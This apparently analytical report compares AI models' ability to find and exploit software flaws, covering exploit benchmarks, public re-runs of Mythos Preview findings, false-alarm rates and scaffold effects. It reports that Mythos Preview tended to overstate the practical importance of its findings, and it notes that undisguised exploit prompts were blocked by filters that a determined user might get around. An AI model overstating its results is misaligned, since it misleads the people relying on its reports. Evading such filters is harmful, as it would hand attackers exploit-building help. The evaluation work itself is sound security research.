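*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) was a broader test, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each model had one two-hour attempt per flaw, with standard defences off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, GPT-5.5 in 120, GPT-5.4 in 54 and Opus 4.6 in 15. The counts are low partly because many of the flaws can't be exploited. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that 60–70% probably can, which makes the maximum about 580. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful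 cases with the defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 and GPT-5.5 in 21.

The conditions were less equal than in ExploitBench. Each model ran in its recommended scaffold, and Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself, and a Claude model alone judged whether Mythos Preview had used the intended flaw. When Wang and colleagues compared that judge with human experts, it wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that had used a different flaw. At the same error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, far too few to erase its lead over GPT-5.5.

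The rule for success made a bigger difference. Both models often succeeded by exploiting a flaw other than the one they had been given, and if those cases count too, Mythos Preview leads by only 226 to 210. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 was ahead, with 22 successes to 12. This counts against the view that Mythos Preview was better at everything, especially since Wang and colleagues consider kernel exploits a particularly strong sign of advanced ability.

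### XBOW's tests on websites

XBOW, which sells automated break-in tests of live websites, was invited by Anthropic to try Mythos Preview early. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how ten XBOW experts tested the model. Their main benchmark consists of open-source web applications, each frozen at a version with a known flaw. The model works inside XBOW's scaffold and can take up to 80 actions, such as running a script. It passes only if it finds a way to exploit the flaw within that limit.

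Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller when XBOW gave both models the same number of actions, and clearer when it gave them the same number of output tokens. At the same estimated running cost, Mythos Preview was not the best model. Anthropic had said it would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and Ziegler found that letting a cheaper model work for longer could give better results for less money.

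XBOW also found that Mythos Preview tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at judging whether a command was safe to run against a client's site (78% correct against 81%), because it applied the rules literally while Opus 4.6 considered their intent. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that companies with access consistently got the best results when they paired the models with experienced security researchers.

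XBOW's test comes closest of these to measuring discovery, because the model has to find the flaw itself. But it covers websites, while the April announcement was mostly about operating systems and browsers. XBOW also sells a way for models to work on live sites, so it has an interest in the finding that access to the live site mattered more than access to the source code.

### The comparison with GPT-5.5

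Many sceptics concluded from AISI's tests that Mythos Preview was nothing special. On 13 May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that AISI had found the two models comparable and that GPT-5.5 was generally available.

The test results seemed to support this, since GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in AISI's first report. But that report was about an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in its development, and the participants in Project Glasswing received a stronger one. According to Epoch AI, the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, so the sceptics had read the results correctly but applied them to the wrong version of the model.

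The newer checkpoint's six completions in ten attempts, against the older one's three, don't by themselves show that it is better. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower adds a little evidence, since no other model has completed it in ten attempts, and ExploitBench adds much more.

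The comparison also suffered from saturation: several of the benchmarks were so easy for both models that they could hardly reveal a difference. Suppose that a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* − *d*)</sup>)

and compare two models with abilities of 3 and 5. On tasks of difficulty 0 they succeed 95% and 99% of the time. In 30 attempts the weaker one would fail once or twice and the stronger one probably not at all, which could easily be luck. On tasks of difficulty 4 the same two models succeed 27% and 73% of the time, and nobody could miss the difference.

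AISI's set of shorter tasks includes six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI keeps the limit, and a deliberately simple scaffold, because without the limit the best models succeed too often for it to estimate the length of task they can handle. This keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

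The harder tests separate the two models better, though they don't all point the same way.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ExploitBench, same scaffold | 18 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| ExploitGym, intended flaw | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 |
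| ExploitGym, any flaw | 226 of 898 | 210 of 898 |
| ExploitGym, Linux kernel only | 12 of 193 | 22 of 193 |
| ExploitGym, successes that survived standard defences | 45 | 21 |

In June Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, into a single score called the Cyber-ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. A seven-month lead means that, on the earlier trend, a model this good would have appeared seven months later. It is not an estimate of how long competitors will need to catch up.

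Epoch AI's estimate is the best summary of the evidence on exploits, but it depends more on Anthropic than one might expect. Much of the lead it estimates comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials in all of these except AISI's ranges, and it also helped develop SCONE-bench, in which models steal simulated money from programs on a blockchain.

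Epoch AI had no comparable evidence on how well models discover flaws. It knew of no benchmark for finding them in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. The closest thing was an unpublished Anthropic test in which a model has to find a flaw and then at least crash the program. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time and Opus 4.8, a later public model, 61.5%. Mythos Preview's lead is real, but much smaller than on ExploitBench.

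The sceptics were therefore wrong about exploits, at least for browsers, but may well have been right about finding flaws on a fixed budget. Anthropic's claim to be ahead was true on the day of the announcement, when the public alternatives included GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Those models had 54 and 15 successes on ExploitGym, against 157 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's lead narrowed when GPT-5.5 came out sixteen days later.

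GPT-5.5 was generally available, but Wang and colleagues tested it through a programme for vetted security researchers, with OpenAI's filters switched off. When they repeated their ordinary prompt with the filters on, OpenAI's system blocked every attempt to build an exploit, 88% of them before the model had used a tool. A member of the public who bought access to GPT-5.5 therefore could not simply have repeated its 120 successes. Wang and colleagues made no effort to disguise their prompt, however, so somebody determined to get around the filters might have done better.

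### Who gets access, and what they can publish

Anthropic decides which outsiders may test Mythos Preview, and the arrangements vary. AISI ran its own tests. XBOW used the model in Claude Code and in its own scaffold. It could not share its results until May, about two months after Anthropic invited it to test the model. Lee and Brumley had a collaboration agreement under which Anthropic ran the trials and gave them the results and transcripts to verify.

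The last arrangement is better than taking a developer's word, since the transcripts show what the model did at each turn and the scoring is automatic, but the developer still chooses which attempts to hand over. Readers also see less than the evaluators did. Lee and Brumley published the transcripts of all the public models, including GPT-5.5's failed attempts, but Epoch AI found no Mythos Preview runs in the public archive and had to take the model's scores from the benchmark's website. Only Anthropic and its collaborators can therefore study how Mythos Preview succeeded.

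Epoch AI found similar gaps in results from AISI and XBOW. It had to read many of AISI's results off published charts, and it left Cooling Tower out of Mythos Preview's score because AISI had reported completed attempts but not the average number of steps. It also took XBOW's numbers from a chart and could not confirm further details with the company.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full transcript of a working browser exploit would help attackers, and published tasks soon end up in training data. But evaluators would lose nothing by stating which checkpoint they tested, who ran the trials and how many attempts they discarded. If the first reports on Mythos Preview had made the checkpoint clear, much of the argument about GPT-5.5 would not have started.

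A public benchmark also allows some comparison without access to the withheld model. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the company's new model as "competitive" with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI could make the comparison because Lee and Brumley had published both the test and Mythos Preview's score. OpenAI ran the test itself, with five attempts per bug where Lee and Brumley had counted three, so its result isn't directly comparable with the 18 of 41. Outsiders could not immediately repeat OpenAI's test because, at the American government's request, the company first gave GPT‑5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government.

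## Re-running the showcased results on public models

An outsider without access to Mythos Preview can test whether a public model finds a flaw that Anthropic has published by giving it the unrepaired code. Fort did this in April with small, cheap models and concluded that they could recover much of Anthropic's analysis. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported his results and similar ones from a second security company. On 17 April, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tried five public models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none could reliably find the same two flaws without very revealing hints. The results are compatible because the companies gave the models different things to look at.

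### How to set up a re-run

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, followed the most careful procedure so far. They work at University College London and tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. A complete re-run takes seven steps:

1. Choose flaws for which the vulnerable code, the repair and a full explanation are all public. This leaves out most of the browser attacks and everything else that Anthropic still keeps secret.
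2. Decide whether the model will see a whole project, one file or one function, and remove anything that gives the answer away. David and Gervais kept catalogue numbers, advisory text, authors' names and dates out of their prompts.
3. Rule out memorised answers by using models trained before the flaw became public, and cut off internet access so that they can't look it up.
4. Fix the number of attempts and the budget for each one, and report them all. The London study allowed three attempts per flaw, with at most 30 uses of a tool and 15 minutes for each stage of an attempt.
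5. Write down what counts as success before seeing any answers. David and Gervais required the right location, the right cause, the input that triggers the flaw and a plausible consequence, and they judged the answers by hand.
6. Add negative controls by running the same prompt on code without the flaw, usually the repaired version.
7. Publish the prompts and the transcripts of every run, including the failures, so that other people can grade them again.

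David and Gervais ran no negative controls, as they acknowledge, and neither did two of the three companies.

A tester should also check that the withheld model found the flaw. The FreeBSD advisory named only "Claude", but flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* reports that Nicholas Carlini has since confirmed by email that the model was Mythos Preview. For some of the FFmpeg flaws in the London study, the link to the model is inferred from who wrote the fix.

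Memorised answers are a bigger problem for a re-run than for the original search. Carlini and colleagues preferred undiscovered flaws to established benchmarks because a model can't have read about a flaw that nobody has reported. Models trained after they published the flaws may have read about them. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 can't have, because they were on sale before the announcement, though either could have learned the general pattern from similar flaws. The FreeBSD flaw is a buffer overflow, in which a program copies data into a space without checking that it fits. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, points out that models have probably seen many such errors in training, so success on this one is little evidence of how they would do on subtler flaws like the one in OpenBSD.

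### From one function to a whole file

Fort did most of the searching for his models. He cut the faulty function out of FreeBSD, explained that it handles data from the network and that the sender controls a certain length, and asked each of eight models to assess it in a single request, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. For OpenBSD, his prompt also suggested considering how the code compares sequence numbers after they wrap around to zero, which is central to the flaw. Even so, only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw, and it proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, wrongly called the OpenBSD code robust.

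Fort acknowledged that this test gives an upper bound on how well the models would do if they had to search by themselves. A reader in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared it to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort argues that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search to the right function anyway.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* gives that defence some support. Vidoc ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in opencode, an open-source coding tool, and gave them one file at a time. The model first planned how to split the file into parts. A separate copy then checked each part and could read the rest of the project to confirm or reject a suspicion. In the FreeBSD example, the plan had 42 parts, and part 30 was the 58 lines around the faulty function. The model therefore chose on its own almost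 the same excerpt that Fort had picked by hand.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found two of the flaws in all three runs: the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library that could mistake a forged certificate for a trusted one. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw, also in all three runs. On FFmpeg, both models identified only the general area of the flaw. On wolfSSL, another cryptography library, the best run found where a check was missing but misunderstood which rule the code was breaking, so it got the consequences wrong. Vidoc Security counted the FFmpeg and wolfSSL results as partial, not as reproductions.

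Semgrep gave each model the same two files from OpenBSD and FreeBSD, without splitting them, and asked it eight times to find the vulnerability. On OpenBSD, none of the 40 runs identified all three elements of the flaw. Qwen 3.6-plus named the right function every time, but only once as its main finding. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 earned partial credit in two of eight runs. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven of eight, but only after reporting something else.

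Semgrep then showed the models only the faulty function, and most did far better. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 had missed the flaw in all eight earlier runs, but now identified at least two of the three elements in all eight. If the change had made no difference, a reversal this complete would happen by chance about once in 6,400 tries. Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs.

Some of the disagreement with Fort comes from differences in grading. Semgrep gave full marks on FreeBSD only if the model stated the limit on the incoming data or the size of the overflow, and no model did so, even when it saw only the function. Fort's table records the size of the overflow for only two of his eight models. Semgrep also wrote that AISLE had given its models a precise description of how the vulnerability works. That is roughly true of the OpenBSD prompt but is not a fair description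 of the FreeBSD one.

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, tests models on nine later and less famous flaws. The blogger took them from Anthropic's list of Mythos findings and believes they became public after the tested models' training data ended. The blogger told each model only which file to examine, but let it read the whole project. The best models, including GPT-5.5 and Google's open-weight Gemma 4, found four of the nine. Gemma 4 got some extra attempts because its server kept crashing. GPT-5.5 Pro found two of four before its $100 budget ran out.

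This test has some weaknesses, most of which the blogger admits. Each model had only one run per flaw, and network access was on, so a model could have looked up the answer. The blogger had also checked beforehand that Opus could recognise each flaw when pointed directly to it. This check sensibly removes unusable cases, but it also removes any flaw that only Mythos Preview could recognise.

David and Gervais likewise gave each model the right file. The models found the intended flaw in six of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw three times and an FFmpeg flaw twice, a Claude model found the FreeBSD flaw once, and Kimi K2 found none. No model found the OpenBSD flaw in nine attempts. The paper lists the Claude model as Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives is dated May 2025 and belongs to the much older Claude Opus 4. The Kimi K2 version also dates from 2025, so only the GPT-5.5 results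 are a good guide to what public models could do in the spring of 2026.

| Study | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | One function, with context or hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full | none |
| Semgrep | One function | 0 of 40 runs in full, most in part | 3 of 40 runs in full, most in part | none |
| Vidoc Security | One file, which the model split up | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs | Botan 6 of 6 runs; FFmpeg and wolfSSL partial |
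| Semgrep | One file | 0 of 40 runs in full, 2 in part | 0 of 40 runs in full, 1 in part | none |
| David and Gervais | One file | 4 of 9 attempts | 0 of 9 attempts | 2 of 36 attempts |
| *Will It Mythos?* | One file, with the project readable | not tested | not tested | 4 of 9 flaws for the best models |

A model finds a flaw only if it examines the right piece of code closely and then recognises what is wrong with it. Its chance of success is therefore a product:

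P(found) = P(examines the right code) × P(recognises the flaw, having examined it)

Fort set the first factor to 1 and measured the second, which was high for FreeBSD and low for OpenBSD. Vidoc brought the first factor close to 1 within a file by splitting the file, which forces the model to spend time on every part. Semgrep's whole-file runs left both factors to the model, and their product was small. The first factor was evidently the main obstacle for Opus 4.6 on OpenBSD, since the model recognised most of the flaw whenever Semgrep showed it the function.

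The London study also limited each copy of a model to one finding, so a copy that noticed the right flaw but chose to submit another candidate failed. The three models submitted 53 candidates in 54 attempts, and David and Gervais say the usual failure was settling too early on something plausible elsewhere in the file. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 reported another of the six flaws, which was in the same file. David and Gervais counted that attempt as a failure but recorded the discovery separately.

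Naming the file gives away less than it seems. *Will It Mythos?* argues that it isn't a hint, because auditors normally go through every file. Anthropic's scaffold also gave each copy of the model one file. But an auditor who goes through every file also has to deal with the model's false alarms about files with nothing wrong in them.

### False alarms

Fort's original tests on FreeBSD and OpenBSD used only vulnerable code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have got a perfect score. Chase Brower, a reader, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran the old and repaired versions through his models and added the results to his article on 9 April.

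Every model found the flaw in the old code in every run. On the repaired code, the six models with three runs each wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-120b was right all three times and Qwen3 32B twice. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 still reported the flaw in every run, so their correct answers on the old code are almost worthless as evidence. Most of the wrong answers assumed that a length could be negative, which its type in the code doesn't allow.

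The prompt was partly responsible for the false alarms, as Fort suspected. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar gave the same pair of functions to several open-weight models without hints. This time GPT-OSS-20b reported a bug in the old version and accepted the repaired one, though in only one run. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

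Even a moderate false-alarm rate is ruinous in a large project, because almost all code is free of serious flaws. Let *π* be the share of functions that contain a flaw, *s* the chance that the model reports a real flaw and *f* the chance that it reports one in a sound function. The share of its reports that are real, called its precision, is

precision = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

If a project has 10,000 functions, 5 of them flawed, a model that finds every flaw but also wrongly flags 30% of the sound functions will report the 5 real flaws and about 3,000 false ones (0.3 × 9,995). Only one report in 600 will be real. Dismissing the false ones at half an hour each would take one person about nine months. For half of the reports to be real, the model could wrongly flag only about one sound function in 2,000.

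Asking the model to check its own reports helps only if its mistakes are independent. Six independent rounds, each passing 30% of the false reports, would leave about two of the 3,000. But GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 repeated their mistake on the repaired function in every run, and further rounds would not remove false reports that a model repeats every time. The error rate of 12 in 18 is probably higher than it would be on ordinary code, because all 18 runs tested a function that had been vulnerable until somebody added one check.

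The real figures are better than in the invented example but still poor. Using Gemma 4 31B, clearbluejar ran a scanner published by AISLE over about 50 FreeBSD files. After the scanner's own checks, 30 findings remained. The researcher compared them all with the source code and found only one real defect, which was not the famous one. Vidoc Security's method faces the same difficulty, because at a 30% false-alarm rate the 41 sound parts of the FreeBSD file would produce about 12 false alarms per run. Vidoc doesn't report the actual number.

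Newer models may be much better at avoiding false positives. *Will It Mythos?* reported perfect precision for GPT-5.5 and two other models, though all nine files in that test contained a real flaw.

Mythos Preview had two advantages over Fort's models in checking its findings. It could run the program and use AddressSanitizer, while Fort's models could not run anything, and it was much better at building exploits. In Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), the company's founder argues that skill at building exploits is valuable even to people who don't want to attack anything, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and lets the user ignore the ones the model imagined. If he is right, this skill also makes a model better at discovery, and a test that only requires models to point out a flaw doesn't measure the full difference between them.

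Mythos is stronger on some kinds of flaw than others. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* tests models on finding flaws where a website fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the record they request. Mythos ranked in the upper half of the field for precision, but 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws it found. An open-weight model beat it on both measures at $4.29 a run. Mythos ran only inside Anthropic's security product, and another AI model judged its answers, so the set-up may explain much of the ranking. The benchmark is still a useful corrective to results based on memory errors, which are easier to check.

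### How much three runs can show

Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of its runs in Vidoc's test and GPT-5.4 in none of its three, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance would produce a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good. Only two of the 20 ways to distribute three successes among six runs give all three to the same model, so the two-sided *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. One more run for each model with the same outcome would have lowered it to 2/70, or about 0.03.

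The evidence that the set-up mattered is stronger. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs when Vidoc had it split the file, but in none of eight when Semgrep did not. The same test gives a p-value of 1/165, or about 0.006. Semgrep's strict grading can't explain the difference, because Opus 4.6 named a different function in all eight runs. The two companies' prompts and tools also differed, so splitting the file may not explain the whole difference.

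Three runs per model are too few to estimate even one success rate well. At the 95% level, three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate from 29% to 100%, three failures with 0% to 71%, and the four out of nine in *Will It Mythos?* with 14% to 79%. David and Gervais concede that their three attempts per flaw are too few to detect a small chance of success, but a small chance may be enough in a large search. Carlini and colleagues described one critical find in a thousand runs on OpenBSD. A public model that succeeded once in a hundred attempts at the right file would nearly always score zero out of three.

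clearbluejar nearly drew the wrong conclusion from a single run. In the first scan of the FreeBSD files, Gemma 4 imagined a safety check that the code doesn't contain and dismissed the flaw. The researcher's first thought was that the model wasn't good enough. In 17 further scans of the same file it found the flaw every time. GPT-OSS-20b was less steady: its finding survived the scanner's checks in 11 of 14 later tries, after failing in the first.

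### The cost of a search and the cost of a success

The successful OpenBSD run cost under $50, but no one could have known in advance which run would succeed, and the whole search cost up to $20,000. Carlini and colleagues also spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs on FFmpeg.

Nearly all the prices in the public re-runs are for finding flaws already known to exist. Vidoc Security spent less than $30 per file, but on files it knew to be faulty. In *Code-Augur* (2026), a research team used a more elaborate scaffold and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a wolfSSL flaw that Mythos had already found. This took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39, but the team also knew where a flaw was. These prices can't be compared with Anthropic's $20,000, which also paid for all the runs that found nothing.

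As a rough comparison, one pass over a project with a thousand files worth checking would cost up to $30,000 with Vidoc's method, somewhat more than Anthropic's search. In the London study, GPT-5.5 cost about $61 for 18 attempts, or $3.40 each, so a pass over the same thousand files would cost about $3,400, a sixth of Anthropic's bill. But GPT-5.5 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts at that budget, and nobody knows how many passes it would need. People would also have to review the reports, and if a model raises many false alarms, their time could easily cost more than the computing.

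Fort argues that cheap models win on this calculation, since a thousand adequate detectives who look everywhere will find more than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. This holds only if the cheap models can recognise the flaw and don't raise too many false alarms. Seven of his eight models failed to explain the OpenBSD flaw in full even when he showed them where to look, and running more of them would not necessarily help. His company, AISLE, has rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with a full scaffold. It also found three previously unknown flaws in FreeBSD in April, the same number that it credits to Carlini.

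### Exclusive to Mythos Preview?

The re-runs show that public models can spot flaws like these, which refutes a popular reading of the April announcement that only a withheld model could. Public models recognised the FreeBSD and Botan flaws easily, and in Vidoc's test at least one recognised the OpenBSD flaw without a human hint about the cause. Cloudflare, which had access to Mythos Preview, reported that in real use other leading models in the same harness found a fair number of the same bugs. A defender who already has a short list of suspicious code can get useful help from a model that anyone can buy.

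These tests don't refute Anthropic's claim that its model is better at searching for flaws, but they offer little support for it. Every tester knew in advance which file contained a flaw, and none measured how many false reports a public model would produce across a whole operating system. Public models also did poorly on the harder examples. In the four company and blog tests, no public model fully reproduced the FFmpeg flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and David and Gervais failed to reproduce it in all nine attempts.

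The re-runs did not test the claim about exploits. Vidoc Security didn't try to build any, and Semgrep and *Will It Mythos?* tested only discovery. Fort asked his models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible answers, but nobody built or ran what they proposed. None of the models thought of the solution that Mythos Preview had used to get around the main practical obstacle. Fort accepts that Mythos Preview may really be ahead in this inventive step, although he expects the gap to narrow once other models have tools.

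Work outside these studies shows that a public model could build at least one of the exploits. On 29 March, three days after FreeBSD published its advisory, the security company Calif asked Claude to build a working exploit for the flaw. Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that Claude succeeded in about eight hours, four of which it spent working, while the human was away for much of the day. According to flyingpenguin, the model was Opus 4.6. Calif started from a published description of the flaw, so it didn't reproduce the discovery, and the FreeBSD flaw was the easiest of Anthropic's main examples. The result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could also have built the browser exploits, which it almost never managed to do in Anthropic's own tests.

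Fort is not the only one in this dispute with something to sell. Vidoc Security ends its article by recommending its own product. Semgrep contradicted AISLE about the models, but Semgrep's practical advice is to let conventional software pick out suspicious code before a model sees it, which is convenient for a company that sells code scanners. Its founder declared his interest and said he was glad that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access. Bruce Schneier, who called the announcement marketing hype and cited Fort's tests as his main evidence, is an adviser to AISLE, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*

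Anthropic has larger interests, because a reputation for having a model too capable to release is good publicity, and a shortage of computing power would have been a less flattering reason to hold it back. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report, based on several unnamed people, that Anthropic was waiting until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. Anthropic could have held the model back for both reasons.

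Published transcripts are the best protection against all these interests. Fort released his in full, so readers can check both the hints and the grades. Semgrep published its test and the results of almost every run, including one in which DeepSeek R1 got full marks for mentioning all the right elements even though it concluded that the code was safe. Vidoc Security published only excerpts from its prompts and a transcript from the FreeBSD case, so outsiders can't count the false alarms in the rest of its results.

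## Separating the model from the software around it

Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw every time in Vidoc Security's scaffold but never when Semgrep gave it the whole file. Results like these have convinced several security companies that the scaffold matters more than the model. But Anthropic's restriction makes sense only if the model matters a great deal. Both sides can be right about different tasks, because how much a scaffold helps depends on the model.

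### What a scaffold adds

A scaffold can carry unfinished work from one request to the next, as well as narrow the search, supply tools and check results. This helps because a model can do only a limited amount of work per request. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, ran into this limit with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public Google model. It could use at most 32,768 tokens to think about a request, and on very hard mathematics problems it almost always used them all. Their scaffold returns the unfinished solution in a new request, with a new token limit, so the model can continue where it stopped.

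The value of retries is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a task has five steps and that a model gets each one right with probability *p*. It completes the task with probability *p*<sup>5</sup>. If a scaffold notices every failed step and lets the model try it once more, the probability rises to [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>]<sup>5</sup>. For two invented models this gives:

| | No retries | One retry per step |
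|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (*p* = 0.80) | 33% | 82% |
| Stronger model (*p* = 0.95) | 77% | 99% |

Changing both the model and the scaffold raises the success rate by 66 points, from 33% to 99%. The scaffold accounts for 49 of those points (about three-quarters) if we add it first, but only 22 (a third) if we change the model first. Neither order is more correct, so the scaffold has no fixed share of the gain.

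In this example the scaffold helps the weaker model more, but with other numbers it helps the stronger one more. If the two models get each step right 50% and 80% of the time, the scaffold adds 21 percentage points to the weaker model's score and 49 to the stronger model's. If the weaker model can never do one of the five steps, it scores zero however many retries it gets.

The example also assumes that the scaffold always detects a failure. In practice the checker is often the same model with a different prompt, so a better model makes the scaffold better too.

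### The crossed experiment

To separate the two contributions, an experimenter has to run every model in every scaffold. With two models and two scaffolds there are four average scores. Write *Y*<sub>00</sub> for the weaker model in the plain scaffold, *Y*<sub>10</sub> for the stronger model in the plain scaffold, *Y*<sub>01</sub> for the weaker model in the better scaffold and *Y*<sub>11</sub> for the stronger model in the better scaffold. Then:

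- model effect = ½[(*Y*<sub>10</sub> − *Y*<sub>00</sub>) + (*Y*<sub>11</sub> − *Y*<sub>01</sub>)]
- scaffold effect = ½[(*Y*<sub>01</sub> − *Y*<sub>00</sub>) + (*Y*<sub>11</sub> − *Y*<sub>10</sub>)]
- interaction = (*Y*<sub>11</sub> − *Y*<sub>10</sub>) − (*Y*<sub>01</sub> − *Y*<sub>00</sub>)

The first two, called main effects, are the average rise in score when only the model changes and the average rise when only the scaffold changes. The interaction is how much more the scaffold adds to the stronger model than to the weaker one. In the table above, the model effect is about 31 points, the scaffold effect is about 35 and the interaction is about −27, meaning the scaffold adds about 27 points less to the stronger model. Because the interaction is so large, the two averages are a poor guide to what either change would do by itself.

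All four cells need the same budget, because some of a scaffold's apparent benefit comes from the extra work it allows. Without retries, the weaker model could make two complete attempts at the task in at most ten steps, the same maximum as one attempt with retries. At least one of the two attempts would succeed 55% of the time. So 22 of the scaffold's 49 points come from doing more work, and the other 27 come from catching errors early.

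Testing at one token budget isn't enough, either. AISI plotted how far nine models got through The Last Ones, its simulated company network, against the number of tokens they had used. The models got further as their budgets grew, and some kept improving up to 100 million tokens. A weaker model that looks incapable at 10 million tokens may just need a larger budget.

The experimenter should also spend equal effort adapting each scaffold to each model, since a prompt tuned for one model may work badly with another. Running each model in its recommended scaffold, as in ExploitGym, is a reasonable way to find out what each can do, but because the model and scaffold change together, the experimenter can't separate their effects.

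The interaction also takes many attempts to measure, because it is a difference between two differences. When success rates are near 50%, an experimenter needs about 200 independent attempts in each cell for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 20 percentage points at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. Most of the re-runs of Anthropic's showcased flaws involved between one and eight attempts.

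In ExploitBench, a test on bugs in Chrome's V8 engine, Lee and Brumley ran every model with and without automatic reminders, so the effects of model and scaffold can be separated. Mythos Preview exploited 18 bugs without reminders and 16 with them, while GPT-5.5 exploited none either way. This gives an average model effect of 17 bugs, an average scaffold effect of −1 and an interaction of −2. The choice of model accounted for nearly all the difference on this task, but the two scaffolds differed very little. A bigger scaffold change, moving GPT-5.5 into OpenAI's own Codex, let it exploit one more bug.

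### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

A case from mathematics points the other way. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives leading school students six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered, while OpenAI had tested its model itself. The organisers confirmed that Google's five answers were complete and correct, earning 35 of 42 points. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) acknowledges that the organisers did not examine the model or the system around it.

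Public models had done far worse on the same problems. *MathArena* (2025) introduced a project of the same name that tests models on competition problems as soon as they appear, before any model can have trained on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest-scoring of the models on sale before the contest, scored 31.6%, or about 13 points. Huang and Yang then reported that the same model could solve five of the six problems in a scaffold made only of prompts, without web search, code or further training.

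Their scaffold works in a loop:

1. The model writes a solution, following a prompt that asks for rigour and for honesty about gaps.
2. It reviews and improves its own work.
3. With a different prompt, it acts as a verifier and lists every critical error and every unjustified step.
4. Optionally, it reviews that list and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. It corrects the solution and returns to the third step.
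6. The scaffold accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times, and rejects one that keeps failing.

Huang and Yang later repeated the experiment with xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and each model solved the same number of problems. The table lists their results alongside MathArena's and Google's.

| Model | MathArena's test | Huang and Yang's scaffold | Google's own set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
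| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems | no result |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems | no result |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems | no result |
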